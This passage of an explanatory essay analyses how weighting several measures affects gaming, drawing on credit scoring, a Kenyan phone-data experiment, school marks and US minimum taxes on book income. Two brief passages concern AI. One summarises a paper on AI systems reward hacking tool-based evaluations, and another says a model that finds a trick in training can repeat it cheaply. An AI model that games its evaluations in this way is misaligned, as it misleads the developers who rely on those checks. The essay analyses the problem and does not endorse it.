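Frankel and Kartik's college can only move weight from the test to a constant, which means treating applicants more alike. If it had a second measure, it could move the weight there and still distinguish between them. Frankel and Kartik suggest that credit scores should depend relatively more on the length of someone's credit history and less on how much of their credit limit they are using, if the length is harder to manipulate.

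Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* extends this kind of model to several features, each with its own variation in quality and gaming skill. According to Frankel and Kartik, Ball mainly asks how an intermediary, such as a credit-scoring company, should combine the features into one score. The intermediary can commit to its formula but can't control how lenders use the score. A combined score partly gets around the commitment problem, because a lender who sees only that score can't put weight back on the feature that is easiest to game. Ball also finds that, under certain conditions, a decision-maker who can commit should respond less to every feature than at the fixed point, including those that are hard to manipulate.

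The best weight in the school example also depends on whether the same pupils are good at gaming both measures. If the pupils who are best at getting generous marks are equally good at getting coached for the exam, inflation varies least between pupils at w = 0.8, as before. If the two advantages are unrelated (one pupil has a friendly teacher, another has a paid tutor), the variance of inflation is proportional to (1 − w)⁴/c_P² + w⁴/c_Q², which is smallest at about w = 0.72. The best weights are a little more even in this case because unrelated advantages, like luck, partly cancel when the school averages the marks.

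In *The Case for Taxing (All of) Labor Income, Consumption, Capital Income, and Wealth*, the tax scholar David Gamage makes a related argument that tax systems should use several taxes together, because people game each one in different ways and the harm from a tax grows faster than its rate. If the harm grows with the square of the rate, a 40 percent tax on one base does 1,600 units of harm. Two 20 percent taxes, on bases just as large and as easy to manipulate, do 400 units each, or 800 in total.

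This is the same arithmetic as a half weight on two measures that are equally hard to game, and the benefit likewise disappears if one manoeuvre works on both tax bases. A millionaire who games only the wage tax now saves 20 cents on the dollar, but one who moves abroad and escapes both taxes still saves 40.

### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

To use the formula for the best weight, a rule-maker has to know what manipulation costs. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured those costs in a field experiment and used them in setting the weights.

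They chose Kenya because lenders there often judge people by how they use their phones. At the time, an estimated 27 percent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. The economists and the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, developed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, and 1,557 smartphone owners took part. Financial regulations prevented the team from lending money, so it paid participants according to the app's estimate of a personal characteristic, such as their income or intelligence test score.

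For the first few weeks, the team recorded ordinary phone use or paid people for a single behaviour, for example 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text they sent in the evening. It set the rates at random, so it could estimate how much each behaviour changed for each cent of payment. The team's cost model is the one used above, with costs that rise with the square of the change, so 1/c is the number of extra actions a typical person takes for each cent per action:

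| Behaviour | Estimated cost, c | Extra actions a week for each cent |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The pattern makes sense, since texts are easy to send and people have less control over who contacts them. Participants also differed in gaming ability, as Frankel and Kartik's argument requires. Someone at the 90th percentile found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

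The team then created two kinds of rule for guessing each characteristic. The ordinary rule used a standard statistical method (LASSO) and assumed that people would go on using their phones as before. The adjusted rule allowed for the manipulation that its own weights would cause. For income, they paid the following amounts, in cents per action:

| | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
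| Each text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts, so under the ordinary rule people could look richer by texting less. The adjusted rule cut the weight on sending texts by 73 percent but the weight on calls by only 13 percent, because calls were about 14 times as costly to manipulate. It kept some weight on texts because even an evening text, which counts in two rows, carried some information about income.

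In the final weeks, participants received messages such as an offer of up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners. The team randomly decided which rule applied, and whether participants saw the formula and a calculator for working out their earnings. It then compared what it had paid people with what it would have paid if it had known their true characteristics. Across all the characteristics, the typical error (the root mean squared error) was:

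| | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants didn't see the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people could see the formula, the adjusted rule's error was 11 percent lower, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021). When they couldn't, the difference was small and uncertain (p = 0.089). For income alone, the adjusted rule's error was 5 percent lower when people could see the formula, but there were so few observations that chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.495).

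Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 percent. Disclosing the adjusted rule instead led to an error only 9.3 percent higher than that of the ordinary rule kept secret. An earlier version of the study, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (first written in 2018 and revised in July 2023), put these figures at 17 percent and less than 8 percent, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their exact sizes.

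The result favours weights that reflect manipulation costs, but the cost model greatly overestimated the ordinary rule's error under disclosure, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. It also predicted that the adjusted rule would reduce the error by $3.76, but the reduction was 51 cents. The phone data held little information to protect, since it explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income or intelligence. The team judged the rules by how accurate the payments were and didn't add up all the gaming that participants did, so the experiment provides more evidence about making better decisions from manipulable data than about deterrence.

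One alternative to giving easily manipulated behaviour partial weight is to drop it entirely, which is like setting w = 1. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this for income and intelligence and found that it also discarded useful information, sometimes leaving the rule with no information to use. Their adjusted rule did better. However, the simulations relied on the same pessimistic cost model, and nobody tested dropping the behaviour with real participants.

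The other alternative is to keep re-estimating the weights as people adapt, as the college does in Frankel and Kartik's model. In the simulations, this did almost as well as the adjusted rule after about four rounds, then got worse. For intelligence, it eventually did worse than a rule the team never updated. The college's weight settled at 0.68, but with several features the weights may never settle. In one of the team's invented examples, the weight on the most manipulable feature jumped between about 3 and 0 from one round to the next, because each new rule was designed for people who were still gaming the previous one.

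In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also use the payments to test the assumption that costs rise steadily. If costs rise with the square of the change, doubling the payment for each text should double the number of extra texts. Pooled across payment rates, the responses were close to a straight line, except that people seemed to respond less when the app threatened to deduct money, though few participants faced deductions. The team calls the assumption reasonable but imperfect.

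### When gaming has a one-off cost

Some gaming can be done in small steps, such as sending one more text, but other kinds take a lot of time or money before they yield anything. Björkegren and colleagues retell a news story about a man who spent several months and used 30 SIM cards to work out how a phone-based lender approved its loans. He then took $30,000 from the company in a single day. Enron's Project Steele also required large fees.

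Suppose that gaming Q has a one-off cost F and then adds G points to it. It pays once

stake × w × G > F.

With F = 3, G = 10 and a stake of 1, nobody games the exam at a weight below 0.3. Above that, everyone adds the full ten points. The smooth model's advice of 0.8 would be a bad mistake here, because gaming would then bring in 8 and cost only 3. The stake also matters in a new way. If it doubles, the safe limit falls to 0.15.

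To see what this does to the best weight, suppose that gaming of the teacher's mark still gets steadily costlier and that people inflate it by ten points when it is the only measure. It then adds 10(1 − w)² to the final score:

| Weight on the exam | Inflation from P | Inflation from Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 0.29 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.35 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
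| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The best weight is just below 0.3, but it leaves little room for error. If the one-off cost is really 2.5, a weight of 0.29 is too high, and total inflation is 7.9. A cautious school would choose 0.2, accept a total of 6.4 and be safe unless the cost turned out to be less than 2.

If the one-off cost is high, the school should instead put all the weight on the exam. When F is 12, gaming the exam is never worthwhile, even at w = 1. Setting w = 1 therefore removes all the gaming in this example, while any middle weight would needlessly leave some. So the argument for a middle weight depends on how costs rise, not just on Q being harder to game than P.

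The jump at the threshold is sharpest when everyone faces the same cost, as when one coaching company sells the same course to every school. If schools' costs are spread evenly from 1 to 9, none of them games the exam below a weight of 0.1, half do at 0.5 and all do at 0.9. A rule-maker who looked only at the total amount of gaming would see a gradual increase, much as in the Kenyan data. AI training is probably closer to the abrupt case, since a model that has found a trick can repeat it with almost no extra effort.

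A weight that deters gaming over one year can also fail to deter it over several. If a school pays 3 once for coaching materials that work for five years, it gains 50w over that period, so gaming is worthwhile at any weight above 0.06. Once the school has bought the materials, it gains from using them at any weight above zero, so lowering the weight won't make it stop unless the weight reaches zero. Changing the exam enough each year to make old materials useless would mean the school had to pay 3 again every year to keep gaming, which would restore the limit of 0.3.

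## The case that gaming moves instead of falling

In the models so far, people decided separately how much to game each measure. An extra point on the exam took a pupil the same effort whether or not she had spent the week flattering her teacher. But a pupil's free evenings are limited, as is the staff of a company's tax department. If they spend a fixed amount of time on gaming, a new weight can only change how they divide it between the measures.

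Sceptics of partial weights make two separate claims. One is that gaming moves to whatever the weighted measures don't cover. The other is that the second measure was reliable only because nobody gained by distorting it, so giving it weight makes it less reliable.

### Effort follows relative rewards

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, so they preferred a fixed salary.

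In the economists' model, a worker divides effort between several tasks. If an extra hour on one task pays more than an extra hour on another, the worker moves time to the better-paid task. A reward therefore affects what people work on as well as how hard they work.

Suppose a test measures basic skills perfectly and higher-order thinking not at all. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the school of one more unit of effort on each, and let k be how much a teacher's effort on thinking falls when her effort on basic skills rises by one unit. The best reward for a unit of basic skills is then

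B₁ − kB₂.

If basic skills and thinking are both worth 1 and k is 0.6, the school should pay 0.4 for scores, not the full value of 1. If thinking is worth 2, the formula gives −0.2, which would mean paying teachers for lower scores. Teachers could easily lower scores, so the best the school can do is pay nothing for them, even though the test is perfectly accurate. The argument depends on the tasks competing for time. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, k is negative and the school should pay more than 1.

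Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who is remodelling a house. The owner can measure delay but not how carefully the builder works, and a job done with no care is worthless. The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and to divide them as the owner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on care, so the builder stops taking care. The owner therefore does best to pay a fixed fee with no bonus.

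This extreme result depends on extreme assumptions. A builder who takes some pride in the work would move only some of the hours. But the model offers an explanation for why contracts often penalise delay for commercial buildings but rarely for home remodelling. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

A partial weight doesn't weaken incentives overall, so it can't protect work that both measures ignore. Under the model, the remedy would be to lower the stake, for example by making a smaller part of teachers' pay depend on marks.

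*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* applies the same reasoning to AI systems that use tools. It counts the use of each tool as one aspect of quality and the interaction between each pair of tools as another. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 20 tools form 190, so a developer who adds a fixed number of checks per tool covers a smaller share of these aspects as tools are added. However, the argument assumes that each aspect needs its own check, when a single test of whether the finished work is right could catch faults in many of them.

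### Ten hours of gaming

Suppose a pupil has 10 hours for gaming. An hour of flattery raises her teacher's mark by 3 points and does nothing for her exam mark. An hour of drilling on question formats that both the teacher and the examiners use raises each mark by 2 points. If the exam has weight w in her final score and the teacher's mark has weight 1 − w, flattery adds 3(1 − w) points an hour to that score, while drilling adds 2(1 − w) + 2w, which is 2 at any weight. Flattery and drilling add the same amount at w = 1/3.

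| Weight on the exam | Hours of flattery | Hours of drilling | Inflation of P | Inflation of Q | Inflation of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Below one third, the weight makes her flattery count for less but doesn't change her behaviour. Above one third, she stops flattering and spends all 10 hours drilling. At w = 0.5, the inflation of her final score has fallen from 30 points to 20, but she still spends just as many hours gaming it. Raising the weight further doesn't help, because a method that moves both measures equally adds the same number of points to the final score at any weight.

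The final score is more accurate, but the two marks are now inflated by a total of 40 points, up from 30. The 30-point gap that flattery opened between the marks has closed, even though she spends as much time gaming as before.

The sceptics' case is strongest if the pupil games for a fixed 10 hours. Suppose instead that each hour of gaming is more tedious than the last, so that she would give up 0.15h² points to avoid h hours of it. With no weight on the exam, she still games for 10 hours. At any weight above one third, she stops after 6.7 hours, and her final score is 13.3 points too high. The weight now cuts her gaming time by a third, though raising it above one third still brings no further benefit. The fixed case probably fits a salaried tax department with no other work better than it fits a pupil who has other things she would rather do.

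*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) uses the same 3 and 2 but reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. Its student can cheat on a test, copy homework answers from the internet or study. A unit of effort raises the test mark by 3 if spent cheating, the homework mark by 3 if spent copying, and both marks by 2 if spent studying. If marks rise in proportion to effort and the two marks have equal weight, each unit of cheating or copying adds 1.5 to the overall grade and each unit of studying adds 2, so the student studies. Studying remains the best choice for any weight on homework between one third and two thirds.

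The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and only the activity that raises both marks differs. If drilling raises each mark by 2.1 points an hour and studying by 2, then 57 minutes of drilling raises both marks as much as an hour of study. A pupil who cares only about marks will therefore choose drilling over studying, however the two marks are weighted.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a more general version of this. Suppose studying raised each mark by only 1. The student could get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes to spare. No choice of weights would make studying worthwhile, and neither would a more complicated formula in which higher marks never lower the grade and raising at least one of them always improves it.

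So the school may do better to change the exam than the weight. Suppose it uses unfamiliar question formats, so that an hour of drilling raises the exam mark by only 0.5 points but still raises the teacher's mark by 2. At w = 0.5, the pupil goes back to flattery and inflates her final score by 15 points. At w = 0.8, drilling raises her score more than flattery does, but 10 hours of it add only 8 points. Raising the weight is useful again because Q no longer has the same weakness as P. A second measure that is harder to game may still not be enough if one trick works on both.

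### A measure that nobody had reason to distort

The other claim is a version of Campbell's law, that pressure on a number corrupts it. Accounting scholars have developed it in most detail for book income. They mainly argue against replacing the two income figures with one or imposing a minimum tax on book income, but much of their reasoning also applies to giving book income half weight.

Book income informs investors partly because it includes managers' estimates that the tax authority would not accept. *Book-Tax Conformity for Corporate Income* (Hanlon and Shevlin, 2005) explains that a company that sells on credit has to estimate how much its customers won't pay and deduct that amount from its profit in the year of the sale. For tax, it can't make the deduction until it knows that a particular customer won't pay. Investors learn what managers expect from the estimate, but an auditor can't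 easily prove the estimate wrong.

Suppose managers expect customers to leave $3 million of this year's sales unpaid but report an expected loss of $5 million. With a weight of one half and a tax rate of 20 percent, the extra $2 million saves the company $200,000 in tax. Investors who see the $5 million can't tell whether the customers are unreliable or the managers are saving tax.

Investors may respond by paying less attention to reported profit. Hanlon and Shevlin expect this under a single set of books. They conclude that managers would then have no reason to overstate profit and a strong reason to understate it. A half weight could have the same effect if distrustful investors rewarded an extra dollar of reported profit by less than the 10 cents it adds in tax. That would undermine Shaviro's argument.

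Like Johnson, Hanlon (2021) thinks managers would try to inform investors in other ways, but she warns in *The Possible Weakening of Financial Accounting from Tax Reforms* that the information might reach only some of them. Hanlon and Shevlin add that companies wouldn't calculate such figures under common rules, and they expect small investors to suffer most. Some would leave the market and others would demand a higher return, making it more expensive for companies to raise money.

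Lower reported profits alone don't prove that investors have lost anything, since managers may be exaggerating less. But Hanlon argues that managers would also withhold what they privately know, and she cites studies of how earnings became less informative after the 1986 tax reform.

The earlier model suggests another way investors could lose information. Suppose two companies gain equally from inflating profit, but one pays tax and the other has enough past losses to pay none. Without the weight, both exaggerate by the same amount and investors can still compare them. With a half weight, the taxpayer's gain from inventing a dollar of profit falls from 15 cents to 5, while the other company's stays at 15. Average exaggeration falls, but the companies' different incentives make them harder to compare. Differences of this kind caused the loss of information in Frankel and Kartik's model.

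Share prices and bonuses already depended on book income before governments taxed it, as Enron's managers knew. Politicians had also interfered with the rules for calculating it. When the accounting standards board planned to make companies count stock options as an expense, one senator introduced a bill to block the plan in 1993, and another proposed in 1994 that the SEC be required to approve every new standard. The board backed down. In 2020 Congress let some banks suspend a rule on estimating loan losses. Hanlon and Shevlin, writing before the 2020 law, reasoned that lawmakers who interfered when no tax was at stake would interfere more when tax was. That is plausible, but these cases also show that book income was already under pressure.

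UNC Tax Center's *Open Letter of Concern from 264 Accounting Academics* warns of influence in the other direction, since a private standards board would gain some control over the tax base. The board would be an odd choice for this role because governments often write tax rules to change behaviour. According to testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, the board considers it a failure, to some extent, if firms change their behaviour because of an accounting rule.

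How badly a weight damages Q depends on why Q was hard to manipulate. If examiners keep an exam paper secret and mark it without knowing the pupils' names, the result is hard to falsify however much depends on it, though schools can still coach for it. Book income is less protected because it relies heavily on managers' judgement. Hanlon cites an estimate by Dharmapala that book income responds more strongly to being taxed than taxable income does. If that's right, book income may be easier to manipulate than taxable income once it is taxed, even though it had looked harder.

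Hanlon and Shevlin don't think every link between company accounts and tax rules would be harmful. Companies could write off machines in their accounts as quickly as they do for tax, with little harm to investors. Neither the tax method nor the usual accounting method tracks actual wear, and companies could still disclose how long they expect a machine to last. It would be worse for a software company to account for service contracts under the tax law of the time, which counted several years' payment as income on receipt. Profit would look high in the first year, and the cost of providing the service would come later.

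A government could therefore give weight only to the parts of book income that involve little judgement. But Hanlon and Shevlin doubt that a list of those parts would last, because each industry would lobby for its own exceptions.

Hanlon concedes that accountants may be "protecting our turf", as Shaviro suspects, and that taxing book income might not be so bad. She asks for better estimates of its effects on profit reports, tax revenue and capital markets, and it is fair to ask both sides for them.

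### When displacement is still an improvement

The weight can still be worthwhile when some gaming moves. If people replace 10 hours of one kind of gaming with 7 hours of another, the change is an improvement unless each new hour does at least 1.43 times as much harm as each old one. Even in the example with a fixed 10 hours, the school gains if drilling is less harmful than flattery, perhaps because it teaches the pupil a little algebra. If she uses the time to steal exam papers instead, the school is probably worse off.

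Supporters of a weight can also point out that the new gaming may be more expensive. This helps if it leads people to game less, but it can also lead them to waste more money. Suppose a company pays advisers $1 million for a shelter that cuts its tax by $5 million. A half weight on book income reduces the saving to $2.5 million, or $1.5 million after fees. Another deal costs $2 million, lowers taxable income and book income equally, and saves $4 million at any weight. If investors don't mind the lower profit, the company switches to the second deal and keeps $2 million after costs.

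The government now loses $4 million instead of $5 million, but the company spends an extra $1 million on advisers who could have done useful work. Whether this is progress depends on whether one cares more about tax revenue or wasted resources.

To tell whether a rule change is an improvement, researchers need to know how much time and money people spend on each method of gaming before and after the change, and how much harm each method does. They also need to look at related figures that the rule doesn't check. Firms in Ecuador, for example, reported more sales but offset them by claiming more costs. A comparison group that keeps the old rule would help, because coaching or tax planning might have grown without the change.

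Gaming that raises both measures is the hardest to detect, and finding it requires a third measure with nothing at stake. A school could give a random sample of pupils an anonymous test of the same material in unfamiliar formats. Suppose a pupil's real level is 50. Before the exam is given any weight, her teacher gives her 80 and she gets 50 on the exam. Afterwards she gets 70 on both. If pupils like her still average 50 on the anonymous test, the higher exam marks came from gaming. If they average 60, about half of the 20-point rise on the exam reflects real learning.

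## Does the second measure stay reliable? US taxes on book income

The United States has twice used book income in a minimum tax, so the sceptics' claim that taxing book income makes it less reliable can be checked against what companies did. The first tax, from 1987 to 1989, gave book income half the weight. The second began in 2023 and gave it much more weight. The Treasury has since moved that tax's base back toward taxable income.

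### How the half-gap rule worked

From 1987 to 1989, a US company calculated its regular tax and then a minimum tax of 20 percent on a broader base, and paid whichever was larger. To get the broader base, it took its taxable income and added back certain deductions, mostly for depreciation. Call the result B. If book income was higher than B, the company also added half the difference:

minimum-tax base = B + 0.5 × (book income − B).

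The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustment for the book income of corporations* gives examples. If a company's income is $100 on the first measure and $200 in its accounts, it adds $50 to the first measure. If its income is $300 on the first measure and $200 in its accounts, it adds nothing. A company with a loss of $300 on the first measure and a loss of $200 in its accounts also adds $50, which reduces its loss to $250.

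A 20 percent tax on half the excess adds 10 cents of tax for each extra dollar of book income, but only for companies that owed the minimum tax. In *Firm Responses to Book Income Alternative Minimum Taxes*, the economist Richmond (2024) works out which companies owed it. In 1987 the regular rate was 40 percent, so a company with taxable income of $100 million owed $40 million. If it had no deductions to add back, its minimum tax exceeded that only if its book income was above $300 million. If the whole gap came from deductions that the law added back, the threshold was $200 million. When the regular rate fell to 34 percent in 1988, these thresholds fell to $240 million and $170 million.

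The tax savings in 1987 therefore depended on which tax a company paid:

| | Company on the regular tax | Company on the minimum tax |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a dollar of taxable income (not added back) | 40 cents | 10 cents |
| Leaving a dollar out of book income | 0 | 10 cents |
| Leaving a dollar out of both | 40 cents | 20 cents |

The rule was a limited test of Shaviro's idea, because a company with a moderate gap could still save the full 40 cents on each dollar of income it sheltered until it reached the threshold. Some companies had less than even 10 cents at stake, because if the gap was temporary, as with faster depreciation, they received a credit that could reduce their regular tax in later years. A company that paid 10 cents in 1987 and got it back in 1990 lost only the interest.

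In 1990 a new rule added 75 percent of the gap instead of 50, which raised the marginal tax to 15 cents on the dollar. But it also replaced book income with "adjusted current earnings", which Congress had defined using tax rules. The new measure was meant to be about as broad as book income and included, for example, interest on tax-exempt bonds. Since it didn't depend on what a company told its investors, managers could no longer save tax by reporting less profit. In 1986 Congress couldn't decide between the two measures, so it scheduled one after the other and asked the Treasury to study both.

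### Early evidence that companies reported less

Congress adopted the half-gap rule in 1986, and companies had some time to avoid the new tax by moving profit into that year. Researchers therefore looked for unusually high profits in 1986 and unusually low ones afterwards.

Most of them studied accruals, the part of profit that doesn't match cash coming in or going out, such as an estimate of unpaid bills. Discretionary accruals are what remains after a statistical model has predicted the normal amount from a company's sales and equipment. Richmond summarises the five studies:

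| Study | Companies | What it measured | 1986 | 1987 to 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gramlich (1991) | 351 | Change in total accruals | Higher | Lower |
| Dhaliwal and Wang (1992) | 360 | Gap between book and taxable income | Higher | Lower |
| Manzon (1992) | 151 | Discretionary depreciation | Higher | Lower |
| Boynton, Dobbins and Plesko (1992) | 414 | Discretionary accruals | No change | Lower |
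| Wang (1994) | 56 | Discretionary accruals | Higher | Lower |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the studies picked companies that had paid the minimum tax, according to tax records or the notes to their accounts. These samples left out any company that had cut its reported profit enough to escape the tax, which would have been the clearest case of what the researchers were looking for. The results also conflicted on company size, with Boynton and colleagues finding more avoidance among smaller companies and Manzon finding more among larger ones.

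Discretionary accruals are also an unreliable sign of manipulation. Richmond cites later research on companies that the SEC had caught manipulating their accounts, so the direction of the manipulation was known. The accrual measure often indicated the wrong direction.

Gramlich himself came to doubt the early findings. In 2001 Choi, Gramlich and Thomas criticised how the studies had measured profit, scaled it for company size and chosen which companies to compare. Dhaliwal replied that the original papers had already dealt with these problems.

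### Low tax bills that rise on their own

Richmond also found a problem with using low tax payments before the rule started to identify the companies it was likely to affect. Some of those companies had simply had an unusual year.

Suppose a company has book income of $100 million every year and taxable income that is normally $70 million. In 1986 a one-off deduction reduces its taxable income to $40 million. At that year's rate of 46 percent, it pays $18.4 million in tax, or 18.4 percent of its book income. Dhaliwal and Wang classed companies below 23 percent as likely to face the new tax, so this company would be in their target group. In 1987 the deduction is gone and the gap between book and taxable income shrinks from $60 million to $30 million, so the company seems to have responded to the new tax even though it did nothing.

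Statisticians call this mean reversion. Richmond's main sample has 845 companies with data for every year from 1981 to 1992, and his target group is those whose tax averaged less than 23 percent of book income over 1984 to 1986. To measure mean reversion, he repeated the comparison for years without a tax on book income. He sorted companies by their tax rates in seven earlier periods, from 1977–79 to 1983–85, and followed them up to 1986. The gap shrank in the low-tax companies every time. He then subtracted this normal shrinkage from the change in the gap after 1986.

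Almost none of the estimated effect remained after the correction. Richmond expresses the result as an elasticity, the percentage by which book income changes when the share of it that a company keeps after tax changes by 1 percent. Without the correction he gets 1.65, close to the 1.7 that another economist, Dharmapala, derived from Dhaliwal and Wang's figures. With the correction he gets −0.03 (95 percent confidence interval from −0.63 to 0.56).

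The tax reduced the share of profit that companies kept by 10 percent, so an elasticity of 1.65 would mean that they reported about 16.5 percent less profit. An elasticity of −0.03 means that they reported 0.3 percent more, which is essentially no change. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.6 percent to a rise of 6.3 percent, so a modest response is still possible.

Dhaliwal and Wang had also tried to correct for mean reversion, but Richmond's placebo periods suggest that they didn't remove enough of it. His own correction assumes that low tax rates would have bounced back after 1986 much as they had before. He checked this assumption in several ways, including a simulation in which unusual tax rates lasted twice as long as before, which would have changed his estimates by only about half a percent of company assets. The result also held for different tax-rate cutoffs, different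 industries and a larger sample of 1,237 companies.

### Companies with less reason to report high profit

Richmond's explanation is that investors reward high profits by more than the tax penalises them. In terms of the earlier model, the outside gain from one more dollar of reported profit, m, was usually above 10 cents. If so, companies with a lower m should have responded more. He looked at two groups that might qualify:

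| | Elasticity | 95 percent interval | Implied change in book income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | −0.03 | −0.63 to 0.56 | +0.3 percent |
| Managers with little pay in stock options | 0.77 | −0.41 to 1.95 | −7.7 percent |
| Companies with a marked fall in profit in 1987 | 0.90 | −0.004 to 1.805 | −9.0 percent |

The first group makes sense because stock options give managers a personal reason to keep the share price high. Companies in the second group may have been taking a "big bath", the practice Johnson described of putting losses into a year that is already bad.

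Both estimates point in the expected direction, but both intervals include zero. The pay data begin in 1992, so Richmond has to assume that managers with few options in that year also had few in 1987. The big-bath group has a more serious problem, because he selected it partly on the outcome. A fall in book income narrows the gap, so companies with falling profits are likely to show narrower gaps even if none of them was avoiding tax. The results fit Shaviro's assumption about investors but are weak evidence for it.

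### Revenue without visible deterrence

Richmond's result suggests that the tax did not make company accounts less reliable, but it is less encouraging about whether the tax reduced sheltering.

The gap would have narrowed if managers had sheltered less, because taxable income would have risen, or if they had stopped exaggerating profits or started understating them to save tax. Richmond found no narrowing beyond what mean reversion explains, so the half weight apparently had neither the benefits Shaviro hoped for nor the harm that accounting scholars feared.

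He could still have missed some deterrence, because his estimates rule out only an extra fall in the gap of more than 0.81 percent of company assets. The gap averaged 4 percent of assets across the whole sample in 1985, so an extra fall of up to about a fifth of the average gap is still possible. The target group had larger gaps than the average company, so the same fall would be a smaller share of their gap.

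The gap also would not reveal a company that lowered both figures by the same amount. A company on the minimum tax saved 20 cents for each dollar it took off both. Richmond's separate test, which used discretionary accruals, might have detected this. It found nothing, but that measure is unreliable in his study too.

Companies did pay more. Richmond estimates that the target group's tax rose by 0.29 percent of assets a year more than mean reversion would predict, and by 0.67 percent among companies without foreign income or past losses to reduce their bills. Some of the increase may be due to other parts of the 1986 reform, which also changed deductions and tax rates. He found no clear effect on sales, investment, debt or employment when he compared the two groups. These results could reasonably satisfy a government that only wanted to raise money from profitable companies with low tax bills.

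The effects of a permanent rule are harder to predict. Companies knew that the tax on book income was due to end after three years, which left little time to recover the one-off cost of a new arrangement. They could therefore respond more strongly to a permanent tax than they appeared to in the 1980s.

### Whether investors learn less from accounts

Companies can report the same profit on average while investors learn less from their accounts. Richmond didn't test for this, but accounting scholars have in other settings.

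Hanlon, Laplante and Shevlin (2005) compared how well book income and estimated taxable income explain companies' share returns. Book income explained more, which suggests that investors would lose information if companies had to report taxable income instead. This evidence concerns replacing one measure with the other. Under a half-gap rule, investors still see book income, and the harm depends on how far managers distort it.

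Hanlon, Maydew and Shevlin (2008) come closer to measuring that distortion. They studied another part of the 1986 reform, which made some companies switch from cash to accrual accounting for tax. These companies already used accrual accounting in their reports to investors, so their tax bills now depended more on the same judgements as their reported profits. Their reported profits became less informative relative to other companies'.

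The two episodes involved very different amounts of tax. For a company that had to switch, a judgement that lowered both its reported and its taxable profit by a dollar could save 34 cents at the 1988 rate. A company on the minimum tax could save only 10 cents by leaving a dollar of profit out of its accounts. Accounts might therefore stay informative when the saving is 10 cents but become less informative when it is 34 cents.

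Richmond adds that a little understatement could make accounts more accurate, because it would offset the exaggeration that investors encourage. He accepts that a very high tax on book income would lead managers to understate income too much. As the earlier model showed, the offset is also uneven if only some companies pay the tax.

### The minimum tax since 2023

The current minimum tax is 15 percent of adjusted book income and applies to companies whose adjusted book income averages more than $1 billion over three years. For companies that owe it, each extra dollar of book income adds 15 cents of tax, compared with 10 cents in the 1980s. In the model, these companies gain by understating profit if m is below 15 cents.

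The threshold creates a much stronger incentive to report less profit. Suppose a company that the tax doesn't yet cover expects its average profit to reach $1.02 billion, and it pays $100 million in regular tax. The minimum tax would raise its bill by $53 million, to $153 million. If it reports about $20 million less profit each year, it stays below the threshold and saves more than $2.50 in tax for each dollar of profit it leaves out. Few companies are close enough to the threshold to gain this much, but a test that averages all large companies together could easily miss them.

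Investors didn't seem to expect much manipulation. In *Investor Perceptions of the Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax*, Gaertner, Pflitsch and colleagues studied share prices around the main steps in the law's passage. The companies it targeted lost about 1.4 to 1.8 percent of their value compared with others. If investors had expected companies to avoid the tax by managing their earnings, shares in the companies best placed to do so should have fallen less, but Gaertner and colleagues found no sign of this. The overall losses were consistent with the official forecast that the tax would raise $222 billion over ten years.

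That forecast now looks too high. Bloomberg Tax's *The New CAMT Does Not Meaningfully Alter Corporate Tax Outcomes* (2026), by accounting professors Andrew Belnap and Jeffrey Hoopes, reviews what is known so far about the corporate alternative minimum tax (CAMT). Hoopes also worked on the share-price study. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation had expected the tax to raise more than $34 billion in 2024. Only 15 public companies reported paying it in their annual reports for that year, and five of them accounted for $572 million. The full total must be higher, because it includes the other ten and any private companies, but it would have to be about 60 times that amount to match the forecast.

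Belnap and Hoopes also surveyed tax executives about how the law had affected their companies' tax planning. Of those who answered, 60 percent reported no change, 23.3 percent reported more planning and 13.4 percent reported less. Belnap and Hoopes conclude that the tax hasn't reduced planning and mainly adds paperwork. One executive wrote that many companies were using planning to avoid the tax altogether, and another wrote that thousands had to file the form although few would pay.

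The survey had only 64 respondents, and fewer than a quarter worked for a company that had paid the tax. Their professional body, the Tax Executives Institute, chose people who were interested in the tax or whose companies might owe it. The respondents also have good reason to dislike the work the tax creates. "More planning" could mean either new shelters or hiring someone to calculate the minimum tax.

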